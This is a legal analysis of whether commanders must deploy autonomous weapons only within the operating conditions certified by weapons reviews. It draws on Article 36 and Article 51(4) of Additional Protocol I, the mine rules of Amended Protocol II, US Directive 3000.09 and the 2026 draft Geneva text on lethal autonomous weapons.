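# Commanders' legal duty to deploy autonomous weapons only within certified operating conditions

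## Whether a review's conditions bind a commander as law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This process is called a weapons review. If reviewers find that the law would prohibit the weapon only in some circumstances, they can approve it for the rest. The certified operating conditions are those for which the state tested the weapon and approved it as lawful. For an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it, these conditions may concern the type of target, the terrain, the weather or the presence of civilians. A commander, the person who plans, decides on or authorises an attack, receives these conditions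 from reviewers who may have finished their work years earlier.

Article 36 itself places no duty on the commander. It binds "a High Contracting Party", meaning a state, and the state's duty is to "determine". On a literal reading, the state fulfils that duty once it reaches a finding. The drafters could address individuals when they wanted to, as in Article 57 on precautions in attack, which applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Article 36 contains no comparable phrase.

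Article 36 also does not bind every state. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts more than 170 parties to the Protocol, but the United States and Israel, which both review weapons, have not joined it. Buchan also sees serious difficulties in the claim that the duty has become customary law, which is unwritten and binds states whatever treaties they have joined. One is that fewer than 20 countries are known to review weapons.

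Any legal limit on the commander must therefore come from the rules on attacks, which apply to whoever plans or launches one. One example, adapted from Buchan, is an armed ground vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects targets by pre-programmed criteria. In trials it distinguished combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but did far worse at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. The reviewers approved it for the first set of conditions. Buchan would have reviewers give commanders a "checklist of considerations", and Australia's official guide similarly lets them approve a weapon subject to "employment considerations". A consideration is weaker than a prohibition because a commander need only weigh it. But Buchan also writes in the same article that reviewers must "impose limitations" on a weapon's use, so the wording does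 not settle whether their conditions bind commanders.

### From conditions to illegality in four steps

The case for treating the conditions as limits of law runs as follows, with C standing for the certified operating conditions.

1. The review found the weapon capable of lawful use only in C.
2. Outside C, the commander has no adequate basis for anticipating the weapon's effects.
3. An attack whose effects the commander cannot anticipate and limit is unlawful.
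4. Use of the weapon outside C is therefore unlawful.

If this argument works, a review's conditions bind a commander without a new treaty or even an order, because the general law on attacks already forbids using the weapon outside them. The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise holds only for many weapons and missions, not for all of them.

### What a condition records

The word "only" weakens the opening premise, because a limit may be set for reasons unrelated to the law of war. Buchan stresses that Article 36 requires a legal review and does not require a study of the weapon's efficiency, its ethics, its cost or the policy on its use. But officials assess those things too, and a unit may receive a limit without the reason for it. A maximum speed may be there to stop the vehicle from rolling over, a minimum temperature may protect the battery, and a ban on night use may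 reflect a worry about hitting friendly troops. A commander who exceeds such a limit may disobey an order or wreck an expensive machine, but the review has made no finding about the danger to civilians beyond that limit.

Other conditions restate a rule of law. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. On Buchan's reading, the prohibition on causing unnecessary suffering rules out using it against people, so the reviewer should approve it only for use against structures or unoccupied vehicles. A commander who ignores that condition acts unlawfully, and showing this requires no argument about anticipating effects. The act is unlawful because of the prohibition, and would be even if the reviewers had forgotten to write the condition down.

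The vehicle's limits belong to neither group. They record what the trials showed. Reviewers who test a weapon in dry weather and approve it for dry weather have found it capable of lawful use in those conditions, but the premise needs a finding that it is incapable of lawful use in rain. The vehicle's trials give more support to the premise because they did record a fall in accuracy. However, they compared three favourable conditions together with three unfavourable ones together, and nobody has established how much of the lost accuracy comes from the weather alone. A commander who keeps to low speed and stable ground but goes out in bad weather is therefore using the vehicle in a combination of conditions that the trials did not test.

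The premise that a review's conditions legally bind a commander is therefore sound where reviewers set a limit because tests showed that the weapon could not distinguish lawful targets beyond it. The premise is doubtful where reviewers set the limit only because they had not tested beyond it, and false where the limit serves safety, cost or policy.

### What else the commander may know

A limit based on trials reflects what the reviewers knew when they set it, and the commander may have learned more since. For example, a unit may have run new trials in the rain, with the same sensors and software, and found that the vehicle worked adequately. A commander who then uses the vehicle in the rain is outside C but still has a basis for anticipating what it will do.

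Evidence about the place can matter as much as evidence about the weapon. Buchan borrows an example from Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the law of war. A soldier who hears rustling and fires blindly into dense woodland probably commits an indiscriminate attack. The same shot is probably not indiscriminate if the soldier is crossing enemy territory and intelligence has reported that the enemy plans to attack from that woodland. The soldier has the same rifle and sees no more of the target, but knows more about who is likely to be there. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report that draws on a workshop of 27 legal experts in Stockholm, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) describe a similar proposal from several of the experts, who would judge predictability by how the weapon, its user and the surroundings interact. A commander who knows less than usual about the weapon may make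 up for it by knowing a great deal about the surroundings.

It is harder to say how good the substitute evidence must be. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, does not require certainty. According to Bruun and colleagues, commanders must decide in good faith on the information reasonably available to them, and the law sets no maximum failure rate for a weapon. States and experts have suggested that a user should be "reasonably certain" or have "sufficient assurance" of the weapon's effects, but neither phrase has a numerical threshold.

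This objection has less force for a weapon that relies on machine learning than for a rifle. Buchan warns that such systems can behave unpredictably in new surroundings, and that their developers cannot always explain why they perform as they do. A good record without an explanation may be "more luck than judgement". A few successful runs in drizzle are weak evidence that a weapon will work in a downpour. Buchan accepts that battlefield commanders can in principle review a weapon themselves, probably with a legal adviser, but doubts that they will have the technical knowledge to review an AI-enabled one. The premise is therefore a reasonable starting point, though it does not hold in every case. A commander who uses the weapon outside C no longer has the evidence that justified the approval, and has to replace it with evidence of comparable quality.

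### Limiting effects and anticipating them

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I is the obvious place to look for a rule against attacks with unpredictable effects. It prohibits indiscriminate attacks and defines three kinds:

- (a) attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
- (b) attacks with a method or means of combat that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
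- (c) attacks with a method or means of combat whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

The provision adds that such attacks are "consequently" of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction. It mentions limiting effects but not anticipating them.

Predicting what a weapon will do differs from limiting the harm it can do, because a person can do either without the other. Suppose the commander gives the vehicle a hundred rounds, an hour of battery life and a boundary it cannot cross, in a valley with no civilians. The commander may not know which way the vehicle will turn or when it will fire, but no possible outcome harms a civilian. Conversely, someone who releases a contagious disease may predict its spread quite accurately and be unable to stop it.

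Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, uses disease as the standard example of what point (c) covers, along with malicious software that spreads from a military network into a civilian one. On this reading, point (c) concerns weapons that may strike their targets accurately but then have effects that nobody can control. Machine-gun fire does not have such effects, so if the vehicle fires at the wrong person in fog, the fault lies in how the attack was directed, and points (a) and (b) are the ones to examine.

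The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, argues in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, that users cannot ensure a weapon's effects stay within the law if they cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain those effects in the specific circumstances of use. In the ICRC's view, activating the weapon anyway would be "tantamount to blind firing", and so an indiscriminate attack. For example, the ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate an autonomous weapon against enemy military vehicles without knowing what other objects could trigger a strike, whatever the weapon then hits.

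The argument applies directly to a weather limit. The ICRC holds that users must understand how the weapon's sensors work and whether the weather, the time of day or enemy countermeasures might degrade them. It compares this with using precision-guided munitions. Whoever fires a laser-guided weapon needs to know how a smoke screen affects the laser. By the same reasoning, whoever sends the vehicle out in a storm needs to know how the storm affects its sensors, and the certified operating conditions are a warning that the reviewers could not vouch for the sensors in that weather.

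Two considerations support the ICRC's reading. First, activation is the last point at which a human decision is certain to shape the attack, so a commander who wants to limit the effects must usually do so in advance, which takes foresight. Second, the legal category of blind firing predates the debate over autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues quote a description of attacks under point (a) as unaimed, such as an artillery shell fired blindly. They also report that states generally agree that users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects to a reasonable degree. They found continuing dispute over whether unpredictability alone can be a criterion of illegality, since how much is tolerable so often depends on the setting.

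The contrary view is that existing law judges each attack on its facts. Schmitt wrote the 2013 article in reply to a call by Human Rights Watch for a ban on autonomous weapons. Its remarks on technology are out of date (it stated that no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage), but it draws a still useful distinction between rules on whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and rules on whether a particular use of it is unlawful. Schmitt's example is the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Firing them at troops in open desert could be lawful, but firing them at cities was plainly unlawful, even though the cities contained military objectives, because the missiles could not reliably hit those objectives.

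The United States holds a similar view. In a 2019 paper that Bruun and colleagues summarise, it argued that a commander may lawfully use a weapon's autonomous functions against specific targets that the commander did not know of at activation. It accepted some uncertainty about when and where force will fall, provided the weapon keeps to its programmed type of target and to a set area. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary from a centre at the US military academy at West Point, reports that in March 2026 American delegates in Geneva opposed fixed thresholds and repeated that existing law already demands human judgement where it matters. The delegates were discussing human control over weapons, not certified operating conditions, but a government that rejects fixed thresholds for human control is unlikely to accept that a condition in a review decides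 whether an attack is legal.

The two camps are closer than they appear, because both make lawfulness depend on the facts of a particular use. The ICRC's test depends on what a user can "sufficiently" predict in "the specific circumstances of use". Schmitt accepts that a weapon with no ability to distinguish becomes unlawful on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic. The camps disagree about an attack that is unpredictable but puts no civilian at risk. The answer depends largely on the closing words of Article 51(4). If they describe all attacks under points (a) to (c), blind firing is unlawful wherever it happens. If they are part of the test, an attack is indiscriminate only if it is liable to strike civilians as well as military objectives. The second reading is better because it fits the Scud example and the purpose of Article 51, which is to protect the civilian population,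 though the text does not compel it.

The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits existing law imposes, and it recommends a treaty prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. The draft Geneva text, which government experts drew up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, would ban weapons with unforeseeable effects. But Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the convention's November 2026 conference ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty. For now, unpredictability makes an attack unlawful only if the commander cannot anticipate the effects well enough to keep them within the law. In an attack that cannot reach any civilian, the commander may need to anticipate rather little.

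### An empty desert and a crowded market

Suppose an enemy infantry company has dug in on a desert plain. Several days of reconnaissance have found no civilians within 60 kilometres. A dust storm then puts the vehicle outside its weather limit. The ground is firm, and the commander keeps the speed low, sets a boundary and a time limit, and activates the vehicle.

The four-step argument implies that this attack is unlawful, but under the most natural reading of Article 51(4) it is not indiscriminate. If dust blinds the vehicle's sensors completely, at worst it fires at everything within its boundary, all of which belongs to the enemy. Schmitt says that even a weapon with no ability to tell civilians from combatants could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert.

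That conclusion depends on facts that the storm makes less certain. The dust that degrades the vehicle's sensors also degrades reconnaissance, so herders or refugees could enter the area unseen. Schmitt adds that it must be possible to confine a weapon of this kind to a set area, and the vehicle may leave that area if the storm disrupts its navigation. The target also matters. Article 51(4) protects civilians, but other rules protect enemy soldiers who surrender or are left defenceless by wounds. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons can reliably recognise surrender even in good conditions. An attack on infantry in a dust storm may well be unlawful for that reason, while an attack on an unmanned radar station would not be. The weather limit alone does not determine whether either attack is lawful.

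Every condition on the reviewers' list would hold if the vehicle were moving at walking pace over level paving in a market square on a dry, bright morning. But if a few enemy fighters were standing there among several hundred shoppers, activating the vehicle would very probably be unlawful.

Suppose an autonomous vehicle mistakes one civilian in 500 for a combatant when it operates within its certified conditions, and one in 20 when it operates outside them. If a commander uses it within those conditions in a market where 1,000 civilians pass its sensors, the commander should expect two attacks on civilians. If the commander uses it outside those conditions in a desert with no civilians, the expected number is zero. The certified conditions keep the error rate down, but lawfulness also depends on how many civilians are exposed to that error rate, and the reviewers had no control over where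 the commander would send the vehicle.

Even if the vehicle identified every fighter in the market correctly, it would still be firing a machine gun through a crowd, and the attack could be disproportionate. The law prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Bruun and colleagues quote the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which makes the general point that a means of combat can be perfectly legitimate in some situations and have unlawful effects in others.

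A careful reviewer would have added a limit on the presence of civilians, which would put the market outside C. The ICRC wants a treaty to go further and restrict autonomous weapons to situations where there are no civilians. But even with a limit on civilians, complying with C would not guarantee legality for every weapon. Whether civilian harm is excessive depends on what the attack would gain on that day, which no reviewer can know in advance. Buchan observes that reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, while commanders usually decide on distinction and proportionality because they know the battlefield better. An enemy can also interfere, even in perfect weather on a good road. Buchan mentions the possibility of altering a school bus so that the software classes it as a military transport.

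The conditions still matter to the legal judgement as evidence. A commander who exceeds a limit that reviewers set because the vehicle failed its trials no longer has the main reason to believe it will strike only lawful targets. If civilians may be within reach and the commander has no other good evidence, the attack is indiscriminate, and the review's warning is strong evidence of that. The inference is weaker if the reviewers never tested the vehicle beyond the limit, and it does not apply if they set the limit to preserve the battery. Staying within the limits is evidence that the vehicle would perform as it did in the trials, but it does not settle whether a particular attack was lawful, given its targets and the people nearby.

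### The state's duty to make the conditions effective

If the conditions do not bind the commander directly, the law may still oblige the state to ensure that the commander observes them. The usual basis is common Article 1, the first article of all four Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. The ICRC reads this as a duty both to determine whether weapons can be used lawfully and to ensure that forces use them lawfully. The second duty goes beyond the word "determine" in Article 36 and continues after the weapon is deployed.

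Buchan reaches a similar conclusion. Under common Article 1, a state must keep a weapon off the battlefield if its use would always breach humanitarian law, and must impose limitations or conditions if its use would sometimes do so. Customary law contains the same duty, so it also binds states that never joined Additional Protocol I. Buchan distinguishes this duty from Article 36, which applies from the first study of a weapon and covers every rule of international law that binds the state. Common Article 1 covers only humanitarian law, but it gives the conditions a stronger legal basis on the battlefield.

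Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, also supports a duty to tell commanders about the limits a review finds. If a state's reviewers find that the vehicle cannot tell civilians from soldiers in bad weather, the state could file the finding and issue the vehicle without warning its units. It would have made the determination that Article 36 literally requires, but defeated the purpose of making it. This is a practical danger because, as Buchan notes, states tend to conduct reviews in secret and classify the results, so a commander may never see the document. The state then has to pass on the limits in another form. Guidance that Buchan cites suggests operating procedures or rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where, against whom and how forces may use force. Article 80 of Additional Protocol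 I supports this more explicitly, because it requires parties to give orders and instructions to ensure observance of the Protocol and to supervise their execution.

The International Court of Justice held in 1988, in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, that good faith is not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist. Good faith can govern how a state performs its duties under Article 36 and common Article 1, but it cannot add a duty that neither contains. Common Article 1 requires the state to ensure lawful use, so the state must enforce a condition only to the extent that lawful use depends on it. That includes the vehicle's weather limit wherever civilians might be present, but not a speed limit that protects the suspension.

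The state can also choose how to implement a weather limit. It can issue an order, train its commanders, or install software that prevents activation when the sensors detect heavy rain. If it does none of these things, it breaches its own duty. A commander who never heard of the limit has not legally breached it, although the rules on attacks still apply in full.

When the state does turn the conditions into an order, national military law binds the commander to follow them. This duty is wider than the one under the law on attacks, because the order covers limits set for safety or cost as well as those that protect civilians. A commander under such an order would disobey it by activating the vehicle in the desert storm, even if the attack broke no rule of humanitarian law. Following the order would be no defence in the market example, since the commander could comply with all of it and still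 launch an unlawful attack.

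## Rules that state operating conditions outright: mines, the US directive and the draft Geneva text

Governments can also write conditions of use into a general rule, so that the conditions do not depend on the review of a particular weapon. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty, does this for mines. Directive 3000.09, an internal policy of the US Department of Defense, does it for US autonomous weapons. The draft Geneva text contains conditions for autonomous weapons in general, but it does not yet bind any state.

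### Mines: a fence or a timer

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 framework treaty whose protocols each regulate a particular kind of weapon. Amended Protocol II covers mines, booby-traps and similar devices. More than 100 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. A mine is far simpler than an autonomous vehicle, but once a person has armed or activated either one, nobody decides whom it will hit. The experts who drafted the Geneva text also had instructions to take the convention's existing protocols into account, according to the agenda in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of their 3 September meeting.

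Article 5 of the Protocol allows a force to use anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay directly only if the mines destroy and deactivate themselves to the standard in the technical annex, or if the force keeps them inside a marked area. The marking must be durable and visible to anyone about to enter. To keep civilians out, the force must also enclose the area with a fence or equivalent barrier and have military personnel monitor it. Before leaving, the force must clear the mines or hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties.

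Under the annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. Each mine must also have a back-up feature that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. In a field of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may fail to destroy themselves in the first month, but the back-up may fail in only one of those 100. Manufacturers must design mines to meet these rates. A commander cannot check the rates in the field and has to trust the state that bought the mines.

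Article 6 requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to meet the annex's figures in every case. A force cannot fence the area instead, presumably because ground where mines have just landed is so hard to fence and guard. The Protocol is more lenient about anti-vehicle mines delivered in the same way. They need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and the annex sets no failure rate for them.

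If enemy action forces an army off the ground where its minefield lies, Article 5 releases the army from the duties to guard and clear it, but the duties resume if the army retakes the ground. A separate exemption covers mines that throw their fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees. Soldiers may place these on or above the ground without a marked perimeter for up to 72 hours, but only if their unit stays in the immediate vicinity and monitors the area to keep civilians out.

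These rules apply more widely than Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which binds only states. The drafters wrote "it is prohibited to use" without naming who must comply, and in a civil war on a member state's territory the Protocol binds every party to the conflict, including armed groups. For the individual officer, though, the rules' force still depends largely on the state. Article 14 requires each state to take legislative and other steps to prevent and suppress violations. The state must have its armed forces issue military instructions and operating procedures, and train personnel to a level that matches their duties. It must also ensure penal sanctions against people who, in an armed conflict and contrary to the Protocol, wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians.

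The treaty does not require states to criminalize every breach of its conditions. Suppose an officer lets a minefield's fence collapse and leaves it down for a month, but no civilian happens to walk in. This violates Article 5, but Article 14 does not oblige the state to treat it as a crime. The state must still suppress the violation, most obviously by disciplining the officer for breaking the instructions that Article 14 required the army to issue. Even when a treaty states its conditions in days and percentages, most of the daily pressure on a commander to meet them comes from orders.

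A similar rule for the armed ground vehicle might allow its use only if it shut itself down after a fixed number of hours, or only inside a fenced and monitored area. A commander could check either condition without knowing how the vehicle recognises a combatant. This is the main advantage of the mine rules over a limit such as "good weather", which leaves room for argument about drizzle. But the mine rules do not address accuracy, because a mine does not identify its targets. They protect civilians by keeping them away from the weapon or by disabling it before they return. The vehicle's weather limit guards against misidentification, and a fence would not protect civilians already inside it from that risk.

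Most states have gone further and joined the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, so Article 5's conditions hardly matter to them. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the convention, and Article 5's requirements for fences and timers once again govern how their commanders use these mines.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of commanders

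The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it with a new edition in January 2023. The directive excludes mines but covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

One provision comes close to a plain duty to stay within the certified operating conditions. It requires combatant commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine and approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. Combatant commanders are the senior officers who head organisations such as Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

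This duty applies whatever the reviewers' reason for setting a limit, whereas the argument from the law on attacks depended heavily on that reason. If testers ran the vehicle only in dry weather, sending it out in heavy rain is hard to reconcile with its testing, even if nobody has shown that rain degrades its sensors. A speed limit that protects the suspension also counts, because it is part of the design. An American combatant commander who sent the vehicle into the desert dust storm would probably breach the directive, whether or not the attack broke the law of war. But "consistent with" is looser than "only within", so a commander could fairly argue that using the vehicle in light drizzle was consistent with trials held on a damp morning.

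The larger gap is in the chain of command. The officer who activates the vehicle may be a captain, many ranks below a combatant commander. The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of such a weapon to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. This duty does not mention testing or certification. A limit established in the trials binds the captain if somebody has put it into a safety rule or an order, and the combatant commander has good reason to make sure this happens.

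The directive's 2023 edition also requires testing, training and doctrine to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints, consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing.

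If a commander limits the vehicle to one hour, one valley and dry weather, and rain begins after 40 minutes, the vehicle should stop or contact its operator. If the enemy is jamming the radio, it can only stop. This works only if the vehicle can detect the change. A clock and a satellite receiver are enough to enforce limits on time and area, and a rain sensor is cheap, but it is much harder to build a machine that detects that families have returned to a village. The commander also sets the constraints, so if the commander intends to fight in the rain, this clause does not require the vehicle to stop. Only the duty to respect the vehicle's testing and certification would then restrict its use in rain.

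### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 edition of the US directive required measures to "ensure" that weapons completed their engagements in the intended time frame. The 2023 edition added area and other constraints to this provision, but replaced "ensure" with the weaker "provide sufficient confidence".

There is a good case for the new wording, because trials cannot ensure that a vehicle will stay within its boundary. If engineers send it out 59 times in realistic conditions and it never strays, they can be 95% confident that it will stray in fewer than one run in 20. (A vehicle that strayed once in every 20 runs would have a chance of 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%, of producing such a clean record.) Amended Protocol II allows one mine in 1,000 to remain live after 120 days. To show with the same confidence that the vehicle strays less often than that, the engineers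 would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The drawback is that the directive does not put a number on the failure rate or the confidence. The officials who approve the weapon decide what is sufficient, and the directive allows a waiver of the senior review for urgent military need. Under the older wording, a vehicle that wandered out of its area had plainly fallen short of what the department had promised, but now the department can reply that its confidence was sufficient and that this was one of the rare failures it had accepted. For the commander, the newer wording at least describes more accurately what the tests provide, which is a probability that holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

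### What an internal directive can enforce

The directive has force because the people it covers work for the department. Officials can refuse to approve or field a weapon whose testing falls short. A superior can reprimand a commander who ignores a weapon's limits or remove them from the post.

Criminal punishment is less certain. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, makes it an offence to violate a lawful general order or regulation. But according to the Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets out how to apply the code, prosecutors may be unable to use this offence for regulations that only give general guidance on military functions. Much of Directive 3000.09 assigns tasks to senior offices and looks more like such guidance than a ban on specific conduct. An order forbidding a named unit to activate the vehicle in rain would be far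 easier to enforce.

The directive has little effect outside the department. It does not bind an ally that buys the same vehicle, and a civilian wounded by the vehicle has no claim under it. Other governments can demand that Washington comply with Amended Protocol II, but not with the directive. Departing from it does not by itself make an attack unlawful under the law of war, but may be evidence that a commander took too little care.

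The US government can also rewrite the directive without anyone else's consent, and is doing so. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a national security memorandum, signed by President Trump in June 2026, that required an update of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in September, and *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that the department had still not released a new version late that month. The 2023 edition was therefore still in place, but commanders were relying on wording that the president had ordered the department to change.

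### Must and should in the draft Geneva text

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) developed the draft Geneva text over three years under its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December 2025, shows most clearly how the drafters graded the provisions.

| Subject of the provision | Wording in December 2025 |
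|---|---|
| Using a weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" | "prohibited" |
| Human judgement and control suited to the context | "needed" |
| Limits on types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements | states "should" ensure |
| A defined perimeter, and use against military objects only | states "should" ensure |
| Taking the prohibitions and measures into account in design, development and use | "must" |
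| Legal reviews of new and modified weapons | states "should" conduct |
| Guidance, instructions and training for commanders and operators | states "should" provide |
| Individual accountability through a responsible chain of command | states "must" ensure |
| Preventing and suppressing violations | states "must" take all appropriate steps |

The draft Geneva text uses strong verbs for its general propositions but only recommends the conditions that a commander could check. Under the limits in the third row, a state might allow the armed ground vehicle to attack only armed fighters, for one hour, within one valley, and no more than three times before a person has to reactivate it. Reviewers could put the same limits into its certified operating conditions. But the draft addresses its recommendations to states, so the limits would reach a commander only after a government had turned them into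 an order.

The requirement that the measures "must be taken into account" narrows the gap slightly. A state could reject a time limit for the vehicle and still comply, but only if it had considered one first. The treatment of legal reviews is odder still, because Article 36 already requires them of parties to Additional Protocol I. The drafters dealt with this by introducing the whole list as things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations".

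Under the draft Geneva text, states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, through realistic testing and suitable instructions to operators and the chain of command. They should also train personnel to understand the limits of the weapon's autonomous functions in the circumstances in which they expect to use it. Article 14 of Amended Protocol II is stricter because it obliges states to require both instructions and training. The two texts' provisions on suppressing violations are almost identical, and the drafters seem to have copied the Protocol's.

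The draft's ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit matters most to whether a commander may use a weapon outside its certified operating conditions. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I already contains a duty to limit effects, and the draft would add a duty to anticipate them. The draft partly weakens this addition with the words "as required by IHL [international humanitarian law] in the circumstances of their use". Because of that qualification, the clause does not settle the dispute over the attack in the desert storm. The ICRC could call the attack prohibited, the United States could call it lawful, and both could agree to the clause, which helps explain why it stayed in through several drafts.

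The restriction to "military objects" would have affected the vehicle more directly. Read literally, it lets autonomous weapons target only objects such as tanks and radars, which would exclude a vehicle that uses a machine gun against infantry. By July 2026 the draft no longer included the restriction. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to restore it in a narrower form, limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian service before the strike. Unlike a tank, which is a military objective however it is being used, the bus is one only because of its use, which can end while the weapon is still searching.

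On the last day of the September talks, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair read out an agreed understanding of which weapons the text's definition covers. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a system that chooses its targets from within a category. The chair distinguished such a category from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people planning the attack have chosen themselves. The infantry company in the desert is a specific group. But the vehicle could also choose its targets from the whole class of enemy fighters, so on the chair's reading it appears to fall under the definition even when its commander sends it against one known company.

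### The predictability clause

A requirement that autonomous weapons behave predictably would give legal weight to certified operating conditions, because those are the conditions in which testers have found the weapon predictable enough. The Geneva drafters removed this requirement, restored it and removed it again within a year.

Paragraph 39(c) of the draft report that the chair circulated on 7 July 2026 dealt with predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It would have had states ensure that the functions by which a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets were adequately predictable and reliable. The December 2025 version had no such clause. The ICRC treated the clause as the practical counterpart of the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate. In its view, the two provisions together put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into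 a form that states could apply.

On 3 September the chair presented a new draft and acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain words in the clause as agreed terms of humanitarian law or as having a shared meaning. The chair kept them because many other delegations cared about them, and added an explanation of what they required. The same draft weakened the provision on understanding. The chair explained that it was difficult to ensure that people understood a weapon, so the text would now ensure only that they could. The change makes a considerable difference to a commander, because a state can meet the new wording by printing a manual, while the old wording required the people who used the weapon to understand what the manual said.

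Several states said that day that they would not welcome further cuts. According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for going forward and warned that more deletions could jeopardise the whole package, while Brazil called any further dilution untenable. The next day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours cutting the text, with the cameras off and civil society observers out of the room, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised by IANS. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and another that would have had humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. The campaign group Human Rights Watch said the references to explainability, traceability, design and development were also cut.

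The final text still requires human control and judgement and still restricts systems that cannot operate within the law of armed conflict. IANS does not list the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit among the deletions. If that ban survived, a commander would still have to anticipate the vehicle's effects, but the state would not be committed to supplying a vehicle with predictable behaviour.

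Tan notes that several provisions of Directive 3000.09 resemble those that American diplomats helped to delete in Geneva. The directive requires weapons to function as anticipated in realistic conditions, which is close to requiring predictability. One explanation is that Washington objects less to the standard than to owing other governments compliance with it, since it can revise its own directive at will. The pending revision will test that explanation, because dropping the same requirements would show that Washington objected to the standard itself.

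### Agreement without obligation

The group adopted its report by consensus. The chair gives the date as Friday 4 September, but *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP dispatch in The Express Tribune, reports that 128 countries agreed on Saturday. Both may be right, because the chair had proposed on Friday to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline and keep its official date.

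Agreement on the text did not oblige states to follow it. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and on 3 September France and Portugal reminded their colleagues that they were not negotiating a treaty. The December version had one paragraph that used "shall", the usual verb of treaties, under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully. The chair deleted that paragraph in September. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought that using "should" instead might dilute existing obligations.

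Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated that "must" in the draft text reflects existing obligations and binds each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. Its statement suggests that the drafters had by then changed "should" to "must" for legal reviews. On Türkiye's reading, this change has no effect on states outside the Protocol. Türkiye added that references to human control do not require a person to control a weapon directly at every phase of its use.

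That is one government's interpretation, but it fits the mandate better than the alternative. Governments adopted the text on the understanding that it was not a treaty, so the word "must" cannot have created a new duty for commanders. But a government that joined the consensus on the need for human judgement will find it awkward to deny that need later, and military lawyers may cite the text when they explain what existing law requires.

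### The mandate of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, endorse its text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The main dispute was over whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the convention's 128 parties in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The leading proposal was for a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year.

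Austria had argued for negotiation in September, when the chair presented the report to the conference's preparatory committee. It was disappointed with the result and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Even so, it considered the text a solid basis for a protocol and thought that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. It also feared that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. This is a practical worry for a commander in a coalition, since two allies could field the same vehicle under different limits.

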